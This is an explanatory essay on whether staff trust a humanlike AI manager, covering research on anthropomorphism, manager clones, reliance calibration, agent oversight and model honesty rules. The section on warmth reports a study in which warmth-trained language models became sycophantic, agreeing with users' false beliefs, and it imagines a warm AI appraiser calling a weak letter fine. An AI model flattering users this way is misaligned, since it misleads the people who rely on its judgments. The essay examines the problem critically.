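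Winning or losing the award affected people's ratings of the manager far more than either gender or competence did. In both experiments, it explained about 5% to 8% of the variation in ratings, while the perceived gender of the face explained less than 1%. Tomas's choice of a face for Nora would affect his staff's opinion much less than a single bonus decision would.

A short, true statement of what the software does well might be a better use of his time. It would probably work best if Nora stayed a plain program. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which competence earned more trust than warmth for machine-like chatbots, but less for humanlike ones.

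### Comfort and disappointment

A questionnaire after a 12-minute game can't show much about what it's like to work beside a humanlike AI. Van Zelderen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gets Personal*, interviewed 20 office employees in Switzerland who had put on headsets and entered a virtual office. There, each of them brainstormed with three AI agents in random order:

- a chatbot that answered in text of up to 25 words;
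- a small robot on the desk that spoke;
- Johan or Johanna, a realistic human figure in office clothes that also spoke.

Many participants found the human figure, Johanna, more comforting than the others. One said it felt like someone sitting beside them, while ChatGPT was "a server in California". Participants greeted Johanna, turned to face it and said "please" and "thank you" more often, but tended to give the desk robot short commands.

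Johanna's human appearance also raised employees' expectations. One employee gave the desk robot precise instructions but expected Johanna to interpret looser ones, as a colleague would. Another complained that Johanna gave off an "I don't care" impression by looking at its laptop instead of at the employee. People wouldn't expect eye contact from a chatbot, so they wouldn't be disappointed by the lack of it.

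This could be a serious problem for an AI leader. People doubt that an AI in charge wishes them well, and Nora's warm voice may persuade Ines that it does. If Ines's son falls ill and Nora still assigns her the usual number of cases, she may be more hurt than if the number had come from a plain schedule. But the employees in the virtual office forgave Johan and Johanna more readily when a conversation went wrong, so a human appearance may make people more patient with small mistakes.

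Some employees felt less useful after working with the agents. One was relieved not to have to do the thinking but added that "you're just not so fulfilled with your work". Van Zelderen and colleagues group such feelings under "perceived worthlessness". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025), an article about the study, reports that people felt a loss of autonomy when they relied heavily on AI agents, particularly humanlike ones. But losing the interesting part of a job could make someone feel useless whether or not the AI is humanlike, and 20 interviews can't separate the effect of losing that work from the effect of the AI's humanlike design.

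The agents in this study were assistants and never told anyone what to do. A person who likes Johanna as an assistant might feel quite differently about having it score their letters. Staegemann, Haertel and colleagues (2026), in *A Literature Review on the Employees’ Perspective on Anthropomorphism*, reviewed 18 publications and found similarly mixed results. Humanlike agents were neither clearly good nor clearly bad for employees, and much depended on how the employer had implemented them.

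### The uncanny valley

Some of the Swiss employees found Johan and Johanna unsettling. The usual explanation is the uncanny valley, an idea the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori introduced in 1970. According to *Who is more trustworthy?*, people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human. People then find them eerie and like them much less. The valley is this dip in liking, and people like the robots again once the likeness is nearly perfect.

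The uncanny valley is a rival to the argument about agency, because it could also explain why people react badly to a humanlike boss. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Perceived agency | Uncanny valley |
|---|---|---|
| Why people react badly | Criticism seems intended | The figure looks eerie |
| When they react badly | After criticism | After praise as well as criticism |
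| Which AI is affected | Any that seems to have intentions, even in text | Mainly one with an almost human body or face |
| What might help | Fewer human features when giving criticism | A figure that looks either less human or more convincingly human |

The uncanny valley probably doesn't explain the results for Paul or Archie. People who watched a recording of Paul, the robot, rated its humanlikeness at only 2.7 out of 5 on average, which is well short of almost human, and Archie had no body. The idea fits Johan and Johanna better, although some complaints about them concerned their behaviour, such as slow replies and a lack of eye contact.

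*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* tested appearance more directly, using AI counsellors. People rated the machine-like counsellor as more authentic than the humanlike one (3.86 versus 3.40) but trusted the two about equally. The experiment is hard to interpret because people also attributed more human qualities to the counsellor that looked like a machine. Perhaps a machine that talks sensitively seems more human than a human figure that talks slightly oddly.

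To separate the two explanations for leaders, researchers would need to test three kinds of AI leader (plain, moderately humanlike and almost human), with each kind giving praise in one condition and criticism in another. If people disliked the almost human leader even when it praised them, eeriness would be the better explanation. If they disliked humanlike leaders only after criticism, the cause would more likely be perceived agency.

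### Titles and stakes

A job title can make an AI seem more human without any change in how it looks or talks. *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) compared chatbots with low-status titles, such as "assistant", and high-status ones, such as "manager" or "teacher". For household tasks, managing work tasks and tutoring, people found the chatbots with high-status titles more humanlike and competent, and were more willing to use them. But for managing credit, where a mistake could do more damage, people preferred the assistant.

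Yanit suggests that people feel vulnerable when a lot is at stake, and protect their sense of status by thinking of a high-ranking AI as less human. A simpler explanation may be that the title "assistant" implies the AI works for a person who is still in charge, which people care about more when their money is at risk.

These were customers choosing a service they could refuse. Each level of risk also had its own topic, so people may have been reacting to credit itself rather than to high stakes. Still, the results fit the reluctance to let AI make important decisions alone. If they carry over to the office, Ines's colleagues might not mind a "manager" that divides up the week's disputes, but might want the software that affects their bonuses to be called an assistant and to report to Tomas.

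### Copies of a real manager

Instead of inventing Nora, the firm could have the software imitate Tomas himself. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, call such systems manager clone agents. Developers train them on a manager's messages and decisions, and may also copy the manager's face and voice. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman has released an AI avatar of himself, and companies such as Zoom are piloting digital stand-ins that attend meetings.

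Hu and colleagues held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers invented stories about workplaces full of these clones and discussed them. Participants hoped that a clone could attend meetings in a manager's place, pass information between levels of the organisation, take over routine work and make a manager's guidance available to more people. Both managers and workers worried about who would answer for a clone's decisions and whether it would make them replaceable. They also feared that people would lose informal contact and wouldn't know which messages were authentic.

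Most participants had to imagine all this, so the workshops show what people expect rather than how they would react to a real clone. But the concern about authenticity points to a difference between a clone and other humanlike AI. Ines can assume that nobody meant to hurt her when a plain program gives her a low score. If Tomas criticises her himself, she knows that he meant it and can ask him why. But if his clone tells her in his voice that her letters are too harsh, she can't tell whether Tomas thinks so or has even seen them, and she may resent him for a criticism he never made.

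Praise from a clone has a similar weakness. The clone can send the same compliment to all six people in the department without Tomas knowing, so Ines can't take it as a sign that he read her letter.

A clone does have one advantage over Nora, in that everyone knows whose clone it is. If Tomas has to read its appraisals before they go out and answer for them afterwards, Ines can complain to him. But then he has to do much of the work the clone was supposed to save him. The participants wanted firms to set clear limits on what a clone may do and to let trust develop gradually. A firm could start by having the clone announce meeting times, since it hardly matters whether Tomas chose those words himself.

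## Matching trust to reliability

A firm that lets trust in its AI software develop gradually also needs that trust to match the software's reliability, which is called trust calibration. Calibration requires an appropriate overall level of trust, so that people rely more on an AI that is usually right than on one that often fails. It also requires discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's good outputs from its bad ones.

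Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly.

### Two people who accept 80 outputs

Suppose an AI produces 100 draft letters, of which 80 are right. Tomas has heard that the AI is 80% reliable, so he accepts 80 drafts at random. Ines reads the drafts and also accepts 80, of which 76 are right.

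| | Tomas | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong drafts accepted (over-reliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Right drafts rejected (under-reliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 4 | 16 |

Tomas and Ines look equally trusting because both accept the same number of drafts as the AI gets right. But Tomas accepts 80% of the right drafts and 80% of the wrong ones, so he doesn't tell them apart at all. Ines accepts 95% of the right drafts and only 20% of the wrong ones.

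Getting the overall level of trust right helps surprisingly little by itself. Tomas would do better to accept all 100 drafts if accepting a wrong one does less than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and to reject them all and write the letters himself if it does more. Accepting 80 at random is never the best choice. Ines's selection beats both accepting everything and rejecting everything, unless a wrong letter does very little harm or more than 19 times as much as a needless rejection.

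*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses from following an AI too often or too rarely and losses from failing to tell when to follow it. Some common measures capture only how much people rely on AI. One, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, is the weight people put on advice, the measure behind the finding of algorithm appreciation. That weight can rise because people have become wiser or more gullible.

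Researchers also need to count cases of both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a remedy that just makes people suspicious will reduce the first and increase the second. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people examine an AI's plan, and counted missed errors and needless corrections separately.

### Why reluctance and over-reliance coexist

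Most people say they don't want an AI in charge, yet many use its work without checking it. In *Is Your Co-Worker Human Enough to Trust?*, Talay cites a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG in which 66% of users relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, although only 46% of people were willing to trust AI. The two figures may describe different groups, since the first counts only users.

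This is partly because people differ, and averages can hide their differences. If 80% of the staff in an office accept everything from an AI that is right 80% of the time, and the other 20% accept nothing, average acceptance matches the AI's reliability even though nobody is telling good outputs from bad ones.

Real people seem to divide in a similar way. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. For each person, a chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly, and a button opened a web search. 82 people consulted websites other than AI tools for every question, while 63 never did. The number who never checked might have been higher if the researchers had not removed anyone who copied the chatbot on every question and finished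 in under five minutes.

People were no more likely to check the chatbot when it was wrong than when it was right. Those who generally trusted chatbots more checked less. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because their trust made them agree with it more often without helping them judge when to agree.

Visiting more of these websites wasn't associated with significantly better answers either. But Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions with conflicting sources and took the wrong options from misleading search results, so checking would probably work better on ordinary questions.

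People who are reluctant about AI in general can still rely on it too much once they see its answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

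In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it. In another, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined 35% of the time without AI and 1% with it. In a third, confidence averaged about 30 without AI and 76 with it, even though the share of correct answers was 28% without AI and only 10% with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad. Someone who has seen a chatbot correctly name a film's director may reasonably expect it to get the colour of a uniform right. The experiments clearly show that having an answer available changes what people do, but they are weaker evidence that people were being foolish.

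Timing helps explain why people can be both reluctant to use AI and over-reliant on it. When they decide whether to delegate a task or accept an AI boss, they have no output to judge, so they go by their general opinion of AI. Later, they have a fluent answer that takes effort to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when checking it takes less mental effort than doing the task themselves. Ines may sincerely tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI and still send a plausible AI draft without reading it near the end of the workday.

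Professionals can also underrate an AI in advance. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast.

A campaign telling staff to trust AI less might help the people who never check its output, but it would make things worse for those who already reject good work. Telling everyone to trust it more would have the opposite problem.

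### When a warm manner changes trust

People may treat a voice or a friendly tone as evidence that an AI is accurate, though neither is. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,165 people in the US, in which participants rated a system's information as more accurate when it came as both speech and text than as text alone.

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, but the content was the same. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. The researchers emphasise this result, but warmth had almost as large an effect when the chatbot was right. That second effect fell just short of significance. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general. People with the warm chatbot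 weren't significantly less accurate, so any harm in this experiment was probably modest.

Making a model warmer can also make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite the answers in 1,617 real conversations more warmly without changing the facts. They then further trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on these conversations and compared the warm models with the originals on trivia, medical knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

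| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but these averages are a better guide to the typical effect. The rows with wrong beliefs measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken. For example, a warm model might agree with a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat.

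To check whether any extra training would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a firm that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer training methods may avoid some of the loss of accuracy. The study also tested only the models' answers, not whether users trusted them. But together with the chatbot experiment, the results suggest that warmth can raise agreement while lowering accuracy, both of which worsen calibration.

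If this carries over to appraisals, a warm Nora could be a poor judge of letters. If Ines wrote that she thought her letter was fine and that she has had an awful week, Nora might agree that the letter was fine. Ines would then like Nora more but learn less from her. A warm manner needn't have this effect, though. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. A human manner also doesn't always win people over, since some may resent criticism more from a robot that seems to mean it.

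In doctoral research at Leeds University Business School, Talay aims to separate the effects of an AI's manner from those of its ability. Participants act as HR professionals who evaluate job candidates with an AI assistant. The assistant is either a humanlike avatar or a basic chatbot, and its accuracy is high or lower. Talay plans to measure how much participants say they trust the assistant, how often they follow it, how fast they decide, and physical signs of stress such as changes in heart rate.

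The project outline proposes that both humanlike design and accuracy build trust, but it reports no results yet. The most informative comparison will be between avatars and chatbots of the same accuracy. If people follow the avatar more often than the chatbot even when both are the less accurate versions, they are trusting it more than its performance justifies because of its appearance. Talay would need to measure separately how often people follow good and bad recommendations, because Tomas and Ines would have the same overall rate of compliance.

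### Reliability figures and expressed uncertainty

An employer can tell people how reliable an AI is on each kind of task. Suppose the 100 outputs are now 60 letters, of which 57 are right, and 40 summaries, of which 23 are right. Tomas can't judge individual outputs, but if he knows these figures, he can accept all the letters and write all the summaries himself. He will then accept only 3 wrong outputs but redo 23 good summaries. That is worthwhile if accepting a wrong summary is at least 1.4 times as bad as redoing a good one.

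Reliability figures therefore help people choose a better overall level of trust for each kind of task, but they don't help people spot a bad summary among good ones. People may also need to know how hard the task is for them, as they did when judging strangers' incomes.

Researchers have tried other kinds of information too, but the results are hard to compare. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), researchers in one experiment told people where an AI tended to fail and measured how often they caught errors. In another, researchers added sources and a general disclaimer to misinformation, then measured what people believed and whether they would share the misinformation.

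An AI can help people judge individual outputs by marking the ones it is unsure about, provided the marked outputs are wrong more often than the rest. If it marks 20 of the 100 letters in the original example as doubtful, and 16 of those are wrong, Tomas can reject the marked letters and do exactly as well as Ines. If it marks 20 at random, only about 4 of them will be wrong, and he is no better off than before. A warning under all 100 letters that AI can make mistakes can't help him choose between them.

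GPT-5-mini would be a poor guide here because it was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. In the same study, Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's first choice was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain may have been due to chance. Seeing two answers let people know that the model was unsure, but mostly helped them recognise a good answer.

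Some developers have written rules about uncertainty. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the February 2025 version includes "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the lowest level of rule, and places the rule against sycophancy at a higher level.

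The difference may matter in practice. In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises that customising a model will never override rules above the guideline level, though it only encourages outside developers to keep to this limit. If the two rules kept their levels, a customised assistant could sound surer than it should, but it still shouldn't flatter people. The document also describes the assistant as a tool to empower users and gives maximising their autonomy as an aim, which suggests that they should decide how much to rely on it.

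Anthropic sets high standards of honesty in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models. It lists "calibrated" among honest traits and argues that as AIs become more capable, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

Rules like these help only if models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules. Even if a model passed every test, users would still have to notice the doubts it expresses and act on them.

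### Editing an agent's plan and approving its steps

Another remedy is to involve people while an agent works. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones.

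The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly.

| Task | Neither | Approve steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
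| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Most of these differences may be due to chance, but three are informative. Editing the plan helped with the currency task, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step and the agent then left one out. Editing made results worse for the alarms, where the plan was already right and people could only make it worse. More than three-quarters of the trips went wrong even when people approved each step, but approval still helped, because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request and people could see this when the step came up.

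Neither kind of involvement improved trust calibration. People in every group were asked whether a plan would produce the correct outcome, and their answers matched the plan's quality about half the time. They trusted most plans, good or bad. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

However, the measure of trust in plans is flawed, because He and colleagues counted trust as justified only if experts had given the plan the top rating. The credit card plan fell short of that rating but worked 78% of the time without anyone's help, so people who correctly expected it to work counted as too trusting. The trip plan got the top rating but failed 94% of the time, so people who wrongly expected it to succeed counted as well calibrated. A second measure compared people's trust with the actual result and also showed no benefit from involvement, which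 makes the overall conclusion more convincing.

The participants who approved steps had to approve all of them, including harmless ones. The study therefore doesn't show how well approval would work if an agent asked only before consequential steps, such as making a payment or deleting a file. This form of bounded autonomy is more promising because it requires attention less often, and where mistakes do the most harm. It still works only if the person can see the mistake. If Ines approves a €4,000 payment and the agent shows her only the amount, she won't notice that it is going to the wrong supplier.

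Having money at stake doesn't guarantee careful checking either. In some of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one. In the experiment that reminded people of this before every question, those with AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% of answers right instead of 11%. They said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without AI who faced the same stakes said it 41% of the time. Ten cents is very little, though, and people might be more careful with €4,000.

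### A named person who answers for the AI

Naming a manager who is responsible for an AI's decisions about employees doesn't by itself make the AI more accurate. Delivery riders were more likely to trust such an arrangement when they could see the managers step in, so naming a manager who never does may not reassure people for long. If it did, their trust would match the AI's reliability less closely.

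Suppose Nora scores 100 letters and gets 20 scores wrong. If Tomas signs them all unread, his staff may trust the scores more, but 20 are still wrong. Suppose instead that he hears appeals and always judges them correctly. If the staff appeal 20 scores and 16 of those are wrong, 4 wrong scores remain. If they appeal 20 at random, about 16 remain. A right of appeal therefore works best when people get reasons for each score and can tell which ones to challenge.

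A humanlike design might weaken this remedy. *Could more human AI undermine trust*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, argues that people's trust depends more on an AI's designer when the AI seems to have little agency, and mostly on the AI itself when it seems to have a lot. The article compares the AI to a puppet, whose strings are harder to notice the more animated it is. The argument concerns designers, but staff might similarly take their complaints to Nora and forget that Tomas is responsible. The article also suggests that people feel more betrayed when an AI that seems to have a lot of agency lets them down.

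### Is more acceptance a proper aim?

Tomas wants his staff to accept Nora, and he has a decent case for trying to persuade them. If Nora divides up the disputes more fairly than he did, and people object only because it is software, their resistance hurts them as well as the firm. But in that case he can show them how it divides the work and let them compare the results. If they then accept it, their acceptance will be based on evidence that would change if the software got worse.

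A warm voice might get people to accept an AI leader like Nora sooner. But it would work just as well for bad software, and it would keep working after an update that made Nora's decisions worse. Employers also have an interest in being obeyed whether or not the AI is right. The Minecraft players who felt fairly treated by an AI that underpaid them were, if anything, already too accepting.

The better aim is therefore to make acceptance accurate, even if that sometimes lowers it. Acceptance also depends on more than error rates. Ines could believe that 95% of Nora's scores are right and still want a boss who notices her work and can be sorry for a mistake. No reliability figure would show that she is wrong to want this. For her acceptance to be accurate, she needs to know what the software does well, where it fails and who is responsible for it, but some people who know all this will still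 say no.

Ines also can't reject Nora the way she rejects a bad draft, because the firm has made that choice for her. She can only contest particular decisions. To find out how well this works, Tomas could score a sample of letters himself and see which of Nora's scores his staff had challenged. If they had challenged most of the wrong scores and left most of the right ones alone, he wouldn't need to worry that half his staff still disliked Nora.
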